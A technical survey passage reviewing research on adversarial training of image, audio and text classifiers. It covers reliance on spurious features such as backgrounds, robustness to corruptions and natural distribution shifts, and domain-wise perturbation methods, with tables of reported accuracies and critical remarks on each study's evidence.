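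The main results held for other architectures. Moayeri and colleagues tested ten adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50s and one ℓ2-trained network each of the VGG, DenseNet, ResNeXt, MobileNet and ShuffleNet types. The Wide ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than its clean counterpart's. However, some of the ℓ∞ networks had smaller gaps than the clean network. Lower accuracy may account for part of this, but the researchers note that their theory does not explain it. In their linear model, clean training already reduces reliance on spurious features to zero, so ℓ∞ adversarial training cannot reduce it further.

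### A spurious feature that protects against attacks

If adversarial training rewards robust spurious features, such a feature should also help a cleanly trained network withstand attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by tinting CIFAR-10 images, raising one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule was to make images from the first five classes redder and images from the other five greener. The ratio of images that followed this rule to images that broke it ranged from 1:1, where the tint is useless for predicting the class, to 19:1.

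ResNet-18s were trained, without adversarial training, on images whose tint was linked to their class, then attacked on test images tinted by the same rule. The stronger the link between tint and class, the higher the robust accuracy. The strongest link raised accuracy by up to four times as much under attack as on unattacked images. Making the images brighter or darker instead of tinting them had a similar effect. This is probably because the tint narrows ten classes to five, and an attacker with a small perturbation budget can't remove a change of 64 pixel levels.

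The researchers found a similar result with real backgrounds. They fine-tuned some networks on ImageNet-9 images with the link between background and class intact and others on images with the link broken, then tested each network on the kind of images it was fine-tuned on. In nearly all cases, an intact link raised accuracy under attack more than it raised clean accuracy.

Several earlier papers attributed adversarial examples to spurious features. These experiments contradict that as a general rule, though Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the imperceptible patterns discussed in those papers may differ in kind from tints and backgrounds. The experiments also don't test whether relying on spurious features hurts performance on new data, because the spurious feature stayed correlated with the label throughout.

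### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

The clean predictor in Moayeri and colleagues' linear model ignores spurious inputs, which is unrealistic because classifiers trained on real photographs use them heavily. Wang and colleagues analysed a case in which the clean classifier is already biased, so an attack during training could increase or reduce that bias.

The label y is +1 or −1. A core attribute always equals the label, and a spurious attribute equals it with probability ζ. The classifier sees only a noisy measurement of each attribute, drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ when the attribute is +1 and −μ when it is −1. Wang and colleagues define the separability of a feature as

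m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

where Σ is the covariance of the noise. For a single number with noise of standard deviation 1, this is simply μ². A more separable feature is easier to read.

Since the core measurement is noisy, using the spurious one as well improves accuracy on the training data. Suppose both features have mean 1 and ζ is 0.95. The best linear classifier then gives the spurious feature 0.76 times the weight of the core feature. Its accuracy is about 92% when the attributes agree and 58% when they disagree, which averages to 75% on a balanced test set. A classifier that used only the core feature would be 84% accurate on both groups.

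Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the weights do. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a two-stage proxy. They fit a linear classifier to the clean data, moved every training example one step against that classifier, and fit a second classifier to the moved examples. They then asked whether the second classifier did better or worse than the first on a clean, balanced test set.

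Whether adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features depends on how much of each feature's link with the label the attack removes. This link, measured as the feature's average product with the label, is μ₁ for the core feature and (2ζ − 1)·μ₂ for the spurious feature. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε from both, so it removes a larger share of the weaker link. With ζ = 0.6, both means at 1 and ε = 0.01, it removes 5% of the spurious link but only 1% of the core link. An ℓ2 attack divides its perturbation between the features in proportion to the classifier's weights, so in this case it falls almost entirely on the core feature.

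Solving their equations for four cases, with noise of standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.01, gives the following weights on the spurious feature, as a multiple of the weight on the core feature:

| **Core mean** | **Spurious mean** | **ζ** | **Clean data** | **After ℓ∞ perturbation** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.102 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.346 | 0.345 |
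| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.891 | 0.916 |

Wang and colleagues mapped the change in balanced accuracy for means between 0.5 and 3. They found that when the bias is moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations improve accuracy over a wide range of separabilities. When the bias is severe, ℓ∞ perturbations help if the core feature is more separable than the spurious one, but both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can make the classifier worse if the spurious feature is more separable.

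These gains are real within the model but tiny at this budget, with balanced accuracy rising by about 0.02 percentage points in the first row of the table. Wang and colleagues used a budget of 1, a hundred times larger, to make the effect visible in an illustration. They present the accuracy changes only as heat maps, so the size of the effect is easy to overlook. The printed formula for accuracy after perturbation also contains an error, since it can give values above 100%, although the derivation starts from a correct version.

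The simulations support the pattern better than that formula does. Wang and colleagues generated two-dimensional data of the same form and ran both the proxy and ordinary adversarial training. Both matched the predicted pattern, apart from some scattered exceptions under ℓ2 that look like noise.

These results all come from linear models and synthetic data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images, so nobody can predict whether ℓ∞ training would help on a given photo collection. Still, their result could explain the mixed ℓ∞ findings on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds. In both theories, ℓ∞ training favors features whose link with the label is large compared with ε. A spurious feature meets this condition in Moayeri and colleagues' theory when its scale is large, and in Wang and colleagues' theory when it is easy to separate and rarely conflicts with the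 label.

### Later tests on photographs

Pasted backgrounds look artificial, so *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) used real ImageNet photographs instead. It ranked the images in each class by how strongly they showed the class's typical spurious cues, such as water for otters. For 357 classes, it compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images. Accuracy fell by 10 to 30% for all 89 models when the cues were absent.

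Across models, accuracy without the cues was roughly a linear function of accuracy with them. Adversarially trained models fell below that line, so they lost more accuracy when the cues were removed than their accuracy with the cues would predict. This is better evidence than the ObjectNet ratio because the line comes from the models' results and does not assume proportional losses. One weakness is that the ranking used the neurons of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to detect the cues, which might favour cues that robust networks happen to use.

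In the same study, the variance in the accuracy drop was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models, and the classes with the largest drops were mostly the same across models. A network's reliance on water to recognise otters therefore seems to come mainly from the photographs of otters, and less from the training method.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested networks on photographs that show the spurious cue but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. A network scores 1 if it always gives a higher hummingbird probability to photographs of hummingbirds than to photographs of empty feeders, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s averaged 0.630 and 0.651 over 100 classes. A ConvNeXt-L and a vision transformer, both newer architectures trained on the same ImageNet images without adversarial training, scored 0.803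 and 0.850.

That gap can't be attributed to adversarial training alone. The newer networks classify more than 80% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, while the robust ones classify about 58% correctly, and they differ in size and design. The researchers had also used one of the two robust networks to find the cues. A ResNet-50 trained without adversarial examples would have been the natural comparison.

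Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, do allow a comparison within one architecture. They kept the object in each photograph and had an image generator draw a new background around it, either a realistic scene or a vivid colour. The ResNet-50 accuracies on 1,000 such images were:

| **Training** | **Original** | **Realistic new background** | **Vivid colour** |
|---|---|---|---|
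| Clean | 98.5% | 93.9% | 88.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, budget 4 | 80.9% | 73.7% | 44.4% |

With realistic backgrounds, the clean and ℓ∞ networks each lost about 5% of their accuracy and the ℓ2 network lost 9%, the order Moayeri and colleagues would predict. The robust networks lost much more with the vivid colours. But such scenes are rare in ImageNet, so the test partly measures how the networks handle unfamiliar images as well as a broken correlation. Malik and colleagues also selected photographs that cleanly trained models, including a ResNet-50, usually classify correctly. This raises the clean network's starting score and probably makes it look more reliable than it is.

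The adversarially trained networks that Malik and colleagues tested were all ResNets. The transformers in their study were trained in other ways, so the comparison does not show whether adversarial training has the same effect on a transformer.

Reliance on spurious features can also depend on the variant of adversarial training. Some recent methods use inverse adversarial examples, which are images perturbed to make the network more confident in the right answer, and train the network to respond to attacked images as it does to these examples. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo et al., 2026) reports that a network trained by one such method relied on the background substantially more than a network with standard adversarial training. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024) had already traced a bias towards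 backgrounds to inverse adversarial examples. A background that usually appears with the class is an easy way to raise confidence, and nothing in the method prevents the network from using it.

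## Do adversarially trained models do better on shifted data?

New data can differ from the training set in other ways besides a misleading background. Images can be blurred or come from another camera, and recordings from a microphone left in a forest contain more noise than those from one pointed at a single bird. The claim that adversarial training helps with such shifts can mean three things, and the evidence differs for each: that a network labels more of the shifted inputs correctly, that it still withstands attacks on them, or that its features are a good starting point for training on a new task.

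### Shifts that fit inside the budget

There is a simple argument for expecting adversarially trained models to have decent accuracy on shifted data. Suppose the shifted images are the original images, each changed by at most ε without changing its label. Every shifted image is then a permitted perturbation of an original one, so the network's accuracy on the shifted images can't fall below its robust accuracy on the originals.

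Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, turned this argument into theorems. They measure the size of a shift by the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one distribution into the other. In the version for ℓ∞ attacks, this is the largest change to any pixel value under the best pairing of original and shifted images. Suppose the worst perturbation within a radius of 2r changes a network's loss by at most c, averaged over the training images. Theorem 1 then states that, with probability at least 1 − θ, the average loss on any distribution within distance r exceeds the training loss by at most

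c + M·√( ((2d)^(2D/r² + 1)·log 2 + 2·log(1/θ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of values in each input, M the largest possible loss and D the largest ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) between two inputs.

The first term restates the simple argument, and the second accounts for unrepresentative training examples. Yi and colleagues count it as an advantage that the bound does not grow with the size of the network. For images, however, the second term is enormous. With CIFAR-10 images, 2r = 8/255 and D = 3,072, the exponent is about 25 million, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless the training set has more than 10^94,000,000 images.

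The simple argument is also limited because it gives a lower bound on accuracy, which doesn't guarantee an improvement over clean training. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, that bound is at most 45.8% at a budget of 8 levels, and a cleanly trained network might well score higher on the same shifted images.

Most real shifts are also too large for the guarantee to cover. Yi and colleagues exclude ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, because most of the pixels differ. Even Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5, eleven times the common perturbation budget of 0.5. The guarantee therefore can't explain any benefit adversarial training has against noise of that strength.

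### Corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C, the usual test, applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. They include noise, blur, weather such as fog and snow, and digital changes such as low contrast and JPEG compression. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which contains a tenth of ImageNet's classes. They searched over perturbation budgets for each dataset and norm:

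| **Training** | **CIFAR-10, clean images** | **CIFAR-10, corrupted** | **ImageNet-100, clean images** | **ImageNet-100, corrupted** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

The gain is large on CIFAR-10 but less than one point on ImageNet-100. The gain also depends on using a small budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 brightness level gave the 82.7%, while the usual 8 levels gave 73.8%, slightly worse than clean training. Larger budgets reduce accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. Many earlier papers had concluded that adversarial training does not help against corruptions, but they had tested ready-made networks without adjusting the budget.

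Adversarial training also brought the networks' confidence closer to their accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ℓ2 training reduced the average gap from 16.6% to 10.5%.

Training with Gaussian noise, which takes less computation than adversarial training, did better still on CIFAR-10-C. Kireev and colleagues reached 85.0% accuracy on corrupted images by adding noise to half of the images in each batch, but only 80.5% when they added it to every image. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all random noise of a given strength has about the same length, so a network trained only on noisy images can become too specialised in that length. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it covers the whole ball of permitted perturbations. But since plain noise can beat it, the search for a worst-case perturbation is evidently not essential for the gain.

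The averages hide some losses. Yi and colleagues tested ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity:

| **Corruption** | **Clean training** | **Adversarial, ℓ2** | **Adversarial, ℓ∞** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 34.8% | 70.4% | 80.2% |
| Glass blur | 49.0% | 71.3% | 77.1% |
| JPEG compression | 75.8% | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| Fog | 67.0% | 51.1% | 41.0% |
| Low contrast | 36.8% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
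| Average of all 15 | 57.8% | 71.0% | 73.8% |

Kireev and colleagues also found that fog and low contrast hurt adversarially trained networks more than networks trained on clean images. Yi and colleagues speculate that these corruptions rescale the adversarial perturbation. A related explanation is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences. A pattern strong enough to survive an attack in the original photograph may be too faint for the network to use in the corrupted one.

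Yi and colleagues report an even larger gain on ImageNet-C, from 15.0% to 36.3% with ℓ2 training. That result deserves less weight because the clean network did implausibly badly. A change in brightness alone cut its accuracy from 74.0% to 33.7%. Kireev and colleagues found almost no gain on ImageNet-100. Moayeri and colleagues found that clean and robust networks kept about the same share of their accuracy on ImageNet-C.

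Two studies from 2025 compare adversarially trained networks. Neither includes a network trained only on clean images, so they can show which choices matter but not whether adversarial training helps. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests twelve existing methods and a new one, which averages the weights of networks trained separately on clean images and on two kinds of attack. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new method's accuracy was 3.7 points higher than standard adversarial training's on clean images and 2.6 points higher on the most severely corrupted images (77.8% compared with 75.2%). The better clean accuracy could explain the gain on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, however, clean accuracy rose by only 2.6 points while corrupted accuracy rose by 7.6, so something else must contribute.

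In these tests, resistance to attacks was a poor predictor of resistance to corruptions. MSD, a method that trains against several norms at once, had slightly higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training, averaged over ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and a clean accuracy of 82.9%. But it scored only 45.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 29 points below standard adversarial training. That gap is large enough to suggest a fault in how the MSD network was tested.

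*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found evidence to the contrary. It adversarially fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks with two loss functions and three training schedules, and tested them on six small datasets, giving 1,440 combinations. Each test covered clean images, three kinds of attack and a set of corruptions. With the longest schedule, the rankings of the networks under different kinds of perturbation had an average absolute correlation of 0.80. The best network overall, a convolutional ConvNeXt pre-trained on ordinary labelled images, averaged 66% accuracy across all the tests. Larger networks did consistently better than smaller ones, so architecture and pre-training can matter as much as the adversarial method.

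### New photographs and video frames

Corruptions are artificial, and a network that does well on ordinary images tends to do well on new ones anyway. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to separate the effect of robustness methods from that of ordinary accuracy. For the 78 models trained without any robustness method, accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on a shifted one well. The relationship was nearly linear after they rescaled both accuracies to stretch differences near 0% and 100%.

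Let β(a) be the shifted accuracy that this line predicts for a model with standard accuracy a. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = (shifted accuracy of f) − β(standard accuracy of f)

Taori and colleagues pair this with relative robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy on shifted data when it is trained with the method rather than without it. A useful method should make both measures positive.

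For example, suppose models with 76% accuracy on standard images typically score 64% on shifted ones, and models with 60% typically score 46%. Suppose also that adversarial training takes a typical 76% model down to 60% on standard images and 50% on shifted ones. Its effective robustness is +4 points, because it scores higher on shifted images than other models with 60% standard accuracy typically do. Its relative robustness is −14 points, because it scores lower on those images than the original model did.

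Taori and colleagues found this pattern in video. They took an ordinary frame from each clip, then tested the model on whichever neighbouring frame it got wrong, choosing among frames that look almost the same to people. On two video datasets, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. Yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on the hardest frames than ordinary ResNet-50s. One would expect some effective robustness here, because the test resembles an attack in using the worst of several small changes.

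The results were less favourable on newly collected photographs, such as those in ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Most robustness methods, including adversarial training, left models close to the line that relates standard accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. The main exception was training on much more data, which added only about one or two points for the most accurate models. Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy on ImageNet, so a model that stays on the line also loses accuracy on the shifted data. *Spuriosity Rankings* found that adversarially trained models can even fall below such a line when photographs lack their usual spurious cues.

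Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones only weakly at best. A good score on CIFAR-10-C is therefore little reason to expect a good score on photographs from a new source.

### Bird sound and text

The clearest recent gain on natural data is in audio classification. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings made by people pointing microphones at particular birds, then tested them on recordings from fixed microphones in the field, with background noise and several species calling at once. The networks receive each recording as a spectrogram, an image of the sound's energy at each pitch over time.

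The score is class mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't, averaged over species. Across seven test sets, adversarial training raised the mean score from 0.38 to 0.41 for a ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, which classifies sounds by comparing them with learned examples. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, was on a particularly noisy set. On two other sets, the scores barely changed.

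The cause of the gain is less clear. The training method perturbed the networks' weights as well as their inputs, and Heinrich and colleagues did not test the two separately. They also chose the perturbation budget using field recordings from an eighth location, so they tuned the method partly on shifted data.

The networks had trained against one-step attacks with a budget of 0.1, but ordinary attacks with half that budget still destroyed nearly all their performance. The benefit on field recordings therefore doesn't seem to require much robustness to attacks. Adversarial training may have worked here more as a strong form of data augmentation, which varies the training inputs so that a network relies less on their exact details.

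Gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the main method and 0.75 for a variant that attacks the network's internal features. With only seven test sets, even 0.75 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Adversarial training can also help a little with text. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, while perturbing the numerical vectors that represent its input words. For models trained on short film reviews by experts and tested on long ones by ordinary filmgoers, this raised accuracy from 90.1% to 91.5%. For models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, using telephone conversations for training and face-to-face ones for testing, it raised accuracy from 81.6% to 83.6%. Accuracy on the original kind of text stayed about the same. Results were mixed for judging how similar two sentences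 are.

### Does the protection itself survive a shift?

An adversarially trained network may label a foggy photograph correctly and still be vulnerable to attacks on it. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the robust accuracy of 706 models on shifted images, in 60,700 evaluations. Their 23 shifts were the 15 common corruptions and eight natural datasets, four each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested the models on unshifted images with six attacks unlike those used in training. Some had larger budgets or used other norms, while others changed colours or slightly distorted shapes.

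| **Training data and attack** | **Average fall in robust accuracy, shifted images** | **Average fall, new attacks** | **Predicted ceiling, shifted images** |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 18 points | 18 points | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 20 points | 42 points | 71% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, budget 4/255 | 27 points | 22 points | 43% |

Some shifts lowered robust accuracy far more than the average shift did. Under the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ setup, it fell by 30 points in fog, 32 at low contrast and 38 on CIFAR10-R, which shows the classes in other visual styles. One method, HAT, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average drop was 9.

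Models with higher robust accuracy on ordinary images lost more points on shifted images, which Li and colleagues describe as diminishing returns. But the strongest CIFAR-10 model in their main comparison kept a larger share of its robust accuracy than the weakest. The strongest fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, keeping 63%, and the weakest fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, keeping 58%. Gains in robust accuracy on ordinary images have therefore partly carried over to shifted ones.

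For most shifts, a straight line relating robust accuracy on ordinary images to robust accuracy on shifted ones explained more than 90% of the variation between models. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark, RobustBench, had shown such a trend for only three CIFAR-10 shifts, with 39 models. The relationship was weaker for noise, fog, low contrast, CIFAR10-R and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. For these shifts, it was weaker still when the researchers left out the worst models. The high overall figures therefore overstate how useful the line is for choosing between the best models.

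The predicted ceilings extend each line to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary images. Between the weakest and strongest CIFAR-10 models above, robust accuracy on shifted images rises by 0.70 points for each point on ordinary images. Extending that trend from the strongest model's 70.7% on ordinary images to 100% gives about 65% on shifted images, close to the 66% predicted from the full set of models. For fog on ImageNet, the slope is only about 0.1. These predictions extrapolate far beyond any model in the study, so the ceilings are estimates of what current methods could achieve, not hard limits.

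Clean accuracy on shifted data is a poor guide to robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between the two. CARD-Deck, a leading method for corrupted images, had a clean accuracy of 83.5% on shifted CIFAR-10 data but a robust accuracy of only 0.5%. A ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 64.6% and a robust accuracy of 30.2%.

Training on extra data, real or synthetic, raised robust accuracy on shifted images and moved models slightly above the line. Vision transformers were the furthest above it of the architectures tested. Most other changes, including training against several kinds of attack, brought little improvement on shifted images beyond what the line predicts.

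### Robust features as a starting point

Developers often train a network on a large dataset and then fine-tune it on a smaller one. In 2020, Salman and colleagues reported that adversarial pre-training improves generalization after this second stage. Yi and colleagues adopted their setup, pre-training ResNet-34s on ImageNet and fine-tuning them on CIFAR-10, and then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity:

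| **Pre-training on ImageNet** | **Clean fine-tuning** | **ℓ2 adversarial fine-tuning** |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 71.9% |
| Clean | 69.7% | 71.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 70.6% | 73.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 70.7% | 73.9% |

Adversarial pre-training added about one point over clean pre-training when fine-tuning was clean, and about two when fine-tuning was adversarial. These gains are small, and Yi and colleagues report no range over repeated runs. With clean pre-training, switching from clean to ℓ∞ adversarial fine-tuning added more, about four points.

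Their theoretical bound is too loose to explain the gain. It limits the worst average loss on the new task to the corresponding loss in pre-training plus 2M·TV, where M is again the largest possible loss and TV is the total variation distance between the two image distributions. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same image. ImageNet photographs and enlarged CIFAR-10 images hardly overlap, so TV is close to 1 and the bound is about twice the largest possible loss.

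Robust pre-training seems to help more when fine-tuning can change the network less. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, robustly pre-trained networks took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five passes over the data, and again when it changed only the last layer. When fine-tuning adjusted the whole network over 50 passes, the best of them ranked ninth. The best overall score after 50 passes was also 61% higher than after five passes and 53% higher than with last-layer training, so robust pre-training is most valuable when computing power is limited.

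All the fine-tuning in that study was adversarial, and three of the five test scores were measured under attack. A network that is already robust has a clear advantage in such a comparison, especially if fine-tuning is short. The ranking is good evidence that robustness carries over to new tasks, but weaker evidence that robust features suit those tasks better in other ways.

### Good transfer with poor accuracy under correlation shift

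Robust features can transfer well to new tasks and still lead a classifier to rely on backgrounds. Fine-tuning sets new weights using labels from the new task, and the test images usually come from the same source as the fine-tuning images, so backgrounds that correlate with a label during fine-tuning also correlate with it at test time. Under correlation shift, this correlation changes, and the classifier gets no new labels with which to adjust.

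Suppose two pre-trained networks are fine-tuned on new bird photographs in which the background matches the bird 95% of the time, and that fine-tuning picks whichever single feature works best. The first network's features identify the background perfectly and the bird with 80% accuracy, while the second network's features identify each with 90% accuracy. On test images from the same source, the first network uses the background and scores 95%, while the second uses the bird and scores 90%, so the first appears to transfer better. On a test set where the background matches only half of the time, the first scores 50% and the second still scores 90%.

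Real classifiers combine features, so the contrast would be less extreme. But the Waterbirds experiment of Moayeri and colleagues also trained a new last layer on frozen ImageNet features, and the ℓ2-trained networks relied more on the background than clean ones did. Good transfer shows that a network's features are useful for the new labels, but not which of those features would still predict the labels if the data shifted.

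### Results by kind of shift

The effects below compare adversarial with clean training.

| **Kind of shift** | **Effect of adversarial training** | **Strength of evidence** | **Likely reason** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur and compression | Large accuracy gains on small images with a small budget, little gain on larger images | Strong for CIFAR-10, conflicting for ImageNet | The network relies less on fine pixel detail |
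| Fog and low contrast | Lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Fairly strong: two studies agree | Patterns become too faint for a network that disregards small differences |
| Neighbouring video frames | Better than clean models of equal standard accuracy, but worse than the same architecture with clean training | Moderate: two video datasets | The changes resemble small attacks, but standard accuracy falls |
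| Newly collected photographs | Little or no effective robustness | Strong: 204 models | The changes are much larger than the budget |
| Field recordings of birds | Modest gains, largest on a noisy set | Moderate: one study, seven test sets | The perturbations act as data augmentation |
| Text from another source | Gains of one or two points on some tasks | Weak: one study | Unclear |
| Changed link between background and label | More reliance on backgrounds with ℓ2 training, mixed results with ℓ∞ | Moderate | Backgrounds can be robust features |
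| Attacks on shifted images | Much better protection than clean training, but 18 to 27 points less than on ordinary images | Strong: 706 models | Protection learned on one distribution carries over only in part |
| New task with further training | Small gains on corrupted images, and a clear advantage when adversarial fine-tuning is brief | Moderate | The network already has robust features to reuse |

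## Can adversarial training be redesigned to help under distribution shift?

Standard adversarial training lets a network use backgrounds, because these are usually robust features. Several groups still train against an attacker but have changed what the attacker may alter, or what the network learns from the altered images. They want the network to stop using spurious features as well as fragile ones.

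### One perturbation for a whole domain

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the way the standard attack perturbs each image independently. Its datasets are divided into domains, which are groups of images from one source, style or setting, such as sketches or animals on grass. Images in one domain often have similar backgrounds but different objects, so a perturbation that must work on all of them should act mainly on the background.

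To see why, suppose that the loss gradient of every image with a grass background has a shared part, which concerns the grass, and an image-specific part, which is ten times as long and points in an unrelated direction for each image. An independent ℓ2 attack follows the whole gradient, so it moves the image along the shared direction by only about 0.1ε. A shared attack follows the average gradient, in which the image-specific parts nearly cancel, so it moves every image along the shared direction by almost ε.

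Their main method, MAT, gives each domain between 5 and 20 perturbations, with mixing weights that add up to 1. A training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch from one domain and add the weighted sum of that domain's perturbations to every image.
2. Move the perturbations and mixing weights one gradient step in the direction that raises the average loss.
3. Shorten any perturbation that exceeds the budget ε.
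4. Add the updated sum to the original images and adjust the network to reduce its loss on them.

A second method, LDAT, gives each domain a single perturbation. For each colour channel of an N × N image, the perturbation is the product of an N × l matrix and an l × N matrix, with l at most 20. This simple structure suits repetitive backgrounds such as grass and snow.

Both methods need domain labels and assume that the spurious feature is common to a domain while the core features vary. Some evidence comes from NICO, a set of photographs of objects in labelled settings. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers trained with large independent perturbations, but stayed higher with one shared perturbation per domain.

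The theory is less convincing. Wang and colleagues study a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. Under clean training, a lower bound on the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature rises as that feature becomes more strongly linked to the label. With a shared perturbation, the bound need not rise. But reliance can exceed a lower bound, so the theorem does not prove that reliance falls. The theorem also assumes that the perturbation is small compared with the spurious feature, and under that assumption its condition, as printed, cannot hold on the theorem's dataset.

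A linear classifier is a poor test of shared perturbations. Since w·(x + δ) + b = w·x + (b + w·δ), a shared perturbation only shifts the threshold between the classes. The loss gradients for all images lie along w, so they have no image-specific parts to cancel.

### The link with invariant learning

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) also uses domain labels, but it has no attacker. It looks for features on which one last-layer classifier is optimal in every training domain. If grass indicates a cow 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, a classifier that relies on grass can't be optimal in both. The practical version multiplies the network's output by a number w and adds a penalty for each domain e:

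(dRᵉ/dw at w = 1)²

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in the domain. The penalty is positive if a slight rescaling of the output would reduce that loss.

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare this with the effect of a small attack. Perturbing each image independently raises the average loss by about ε·E‖∇ₓL‖, while using one perturbation for a whole domain raises it by about ε·‖E ∇ₓL‖. The second expression averages the gradients before taking the norm, just as the IRM penalty averages over a domain first. This similarity led them to domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), which keeps one perturbation per domain, updates it by one gradient step per batch, and trains on the perturbed images. DAT is close to MAT with a single perturbation.

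They proved that the two penalties average the same gradients, except that the IRM penalty first weights each gradient by its image and includes some constants from the network's thresholds. The penalties match exactly only if each domain contains a single image, the attack can only rescale that image, and the constants are dropped.

In other cases the penalties can differ. For a linear classifier, the DAT penalty is ε‖w‖ times the gap between the average predicted probability of a class and that class's true share of the domain. If a classifier predicts the right share in every domain, its penalty under a small attack is almost zero, however much it relies on the background. The link is a good reason to try DAT, but it doesn't guarantee that DAT finds invariant features.

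### Most of the gain comes from Colored MNIST

Both groups used DomainBed, a benchmark that trains on some domains and tests on another. These are the accuracies that Wang and colleagues measured with ResNet-18s, or a smaller network for Colored MNIST:

| **Test** | **Clean** | **Independent perturbations** | **LDAT** | **MAT** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST: colour link reversed | 28.1% | 29.1% | 52.5% | 65.4% |
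| NICO: objects in other settings | 73.2% | 69.7% | 74.4% | 74.2% |
| PACS: photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 81.7% | 81.5% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| OfficeHome: everyday objects in four styles | 62.1% | 62.1% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| VLCS: four photo collections | 74.4% | 76.2% | 75.3% | 74.6% |

On average over the five datasets, MAT beats clean training by 8.3 points and LDAT beats it by 5.2. Without Colored MNIST, these leads shrink to 1.0 and 0.4 points.

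The Colored MNIST result also depends on how the researchers chose settings such as the perturbation budget. They picked the settings that did best on images from the test domain, which a developer facing an unknown shift would not have. They say the differences between methods were marginal when they chose settings using validation images from the training domains instead.

When Xin and colleagues chose DAT's settings using test-domain images, DAT raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 58.5% to 68.4%, averaged over three test domains. When they used training-domain images instead, accuracy went from 52.0% to 52.1%, and from 10.0% to 10.2% in the domain where the link between colour and label is reversed. Shared perturbations can therefore make a network ignore colour, but the training data does not show which settings achieve this.

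DAT's gains on other datasets were small (0.5 points on NICO, 0.5 on PACS and 0.1 on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations). The NICO gain is smaller than the differences between the clean baseline accuracies that the two papers list for that dataset, which are 71.4%, 72.1% and 73.2%. In a more direct test of background reliance, models were trained on ImageNet-9 images with the link between background and class intact, then tested on images with that link broken. DAT scored 72.6%, compared with 71.9% for clean training.

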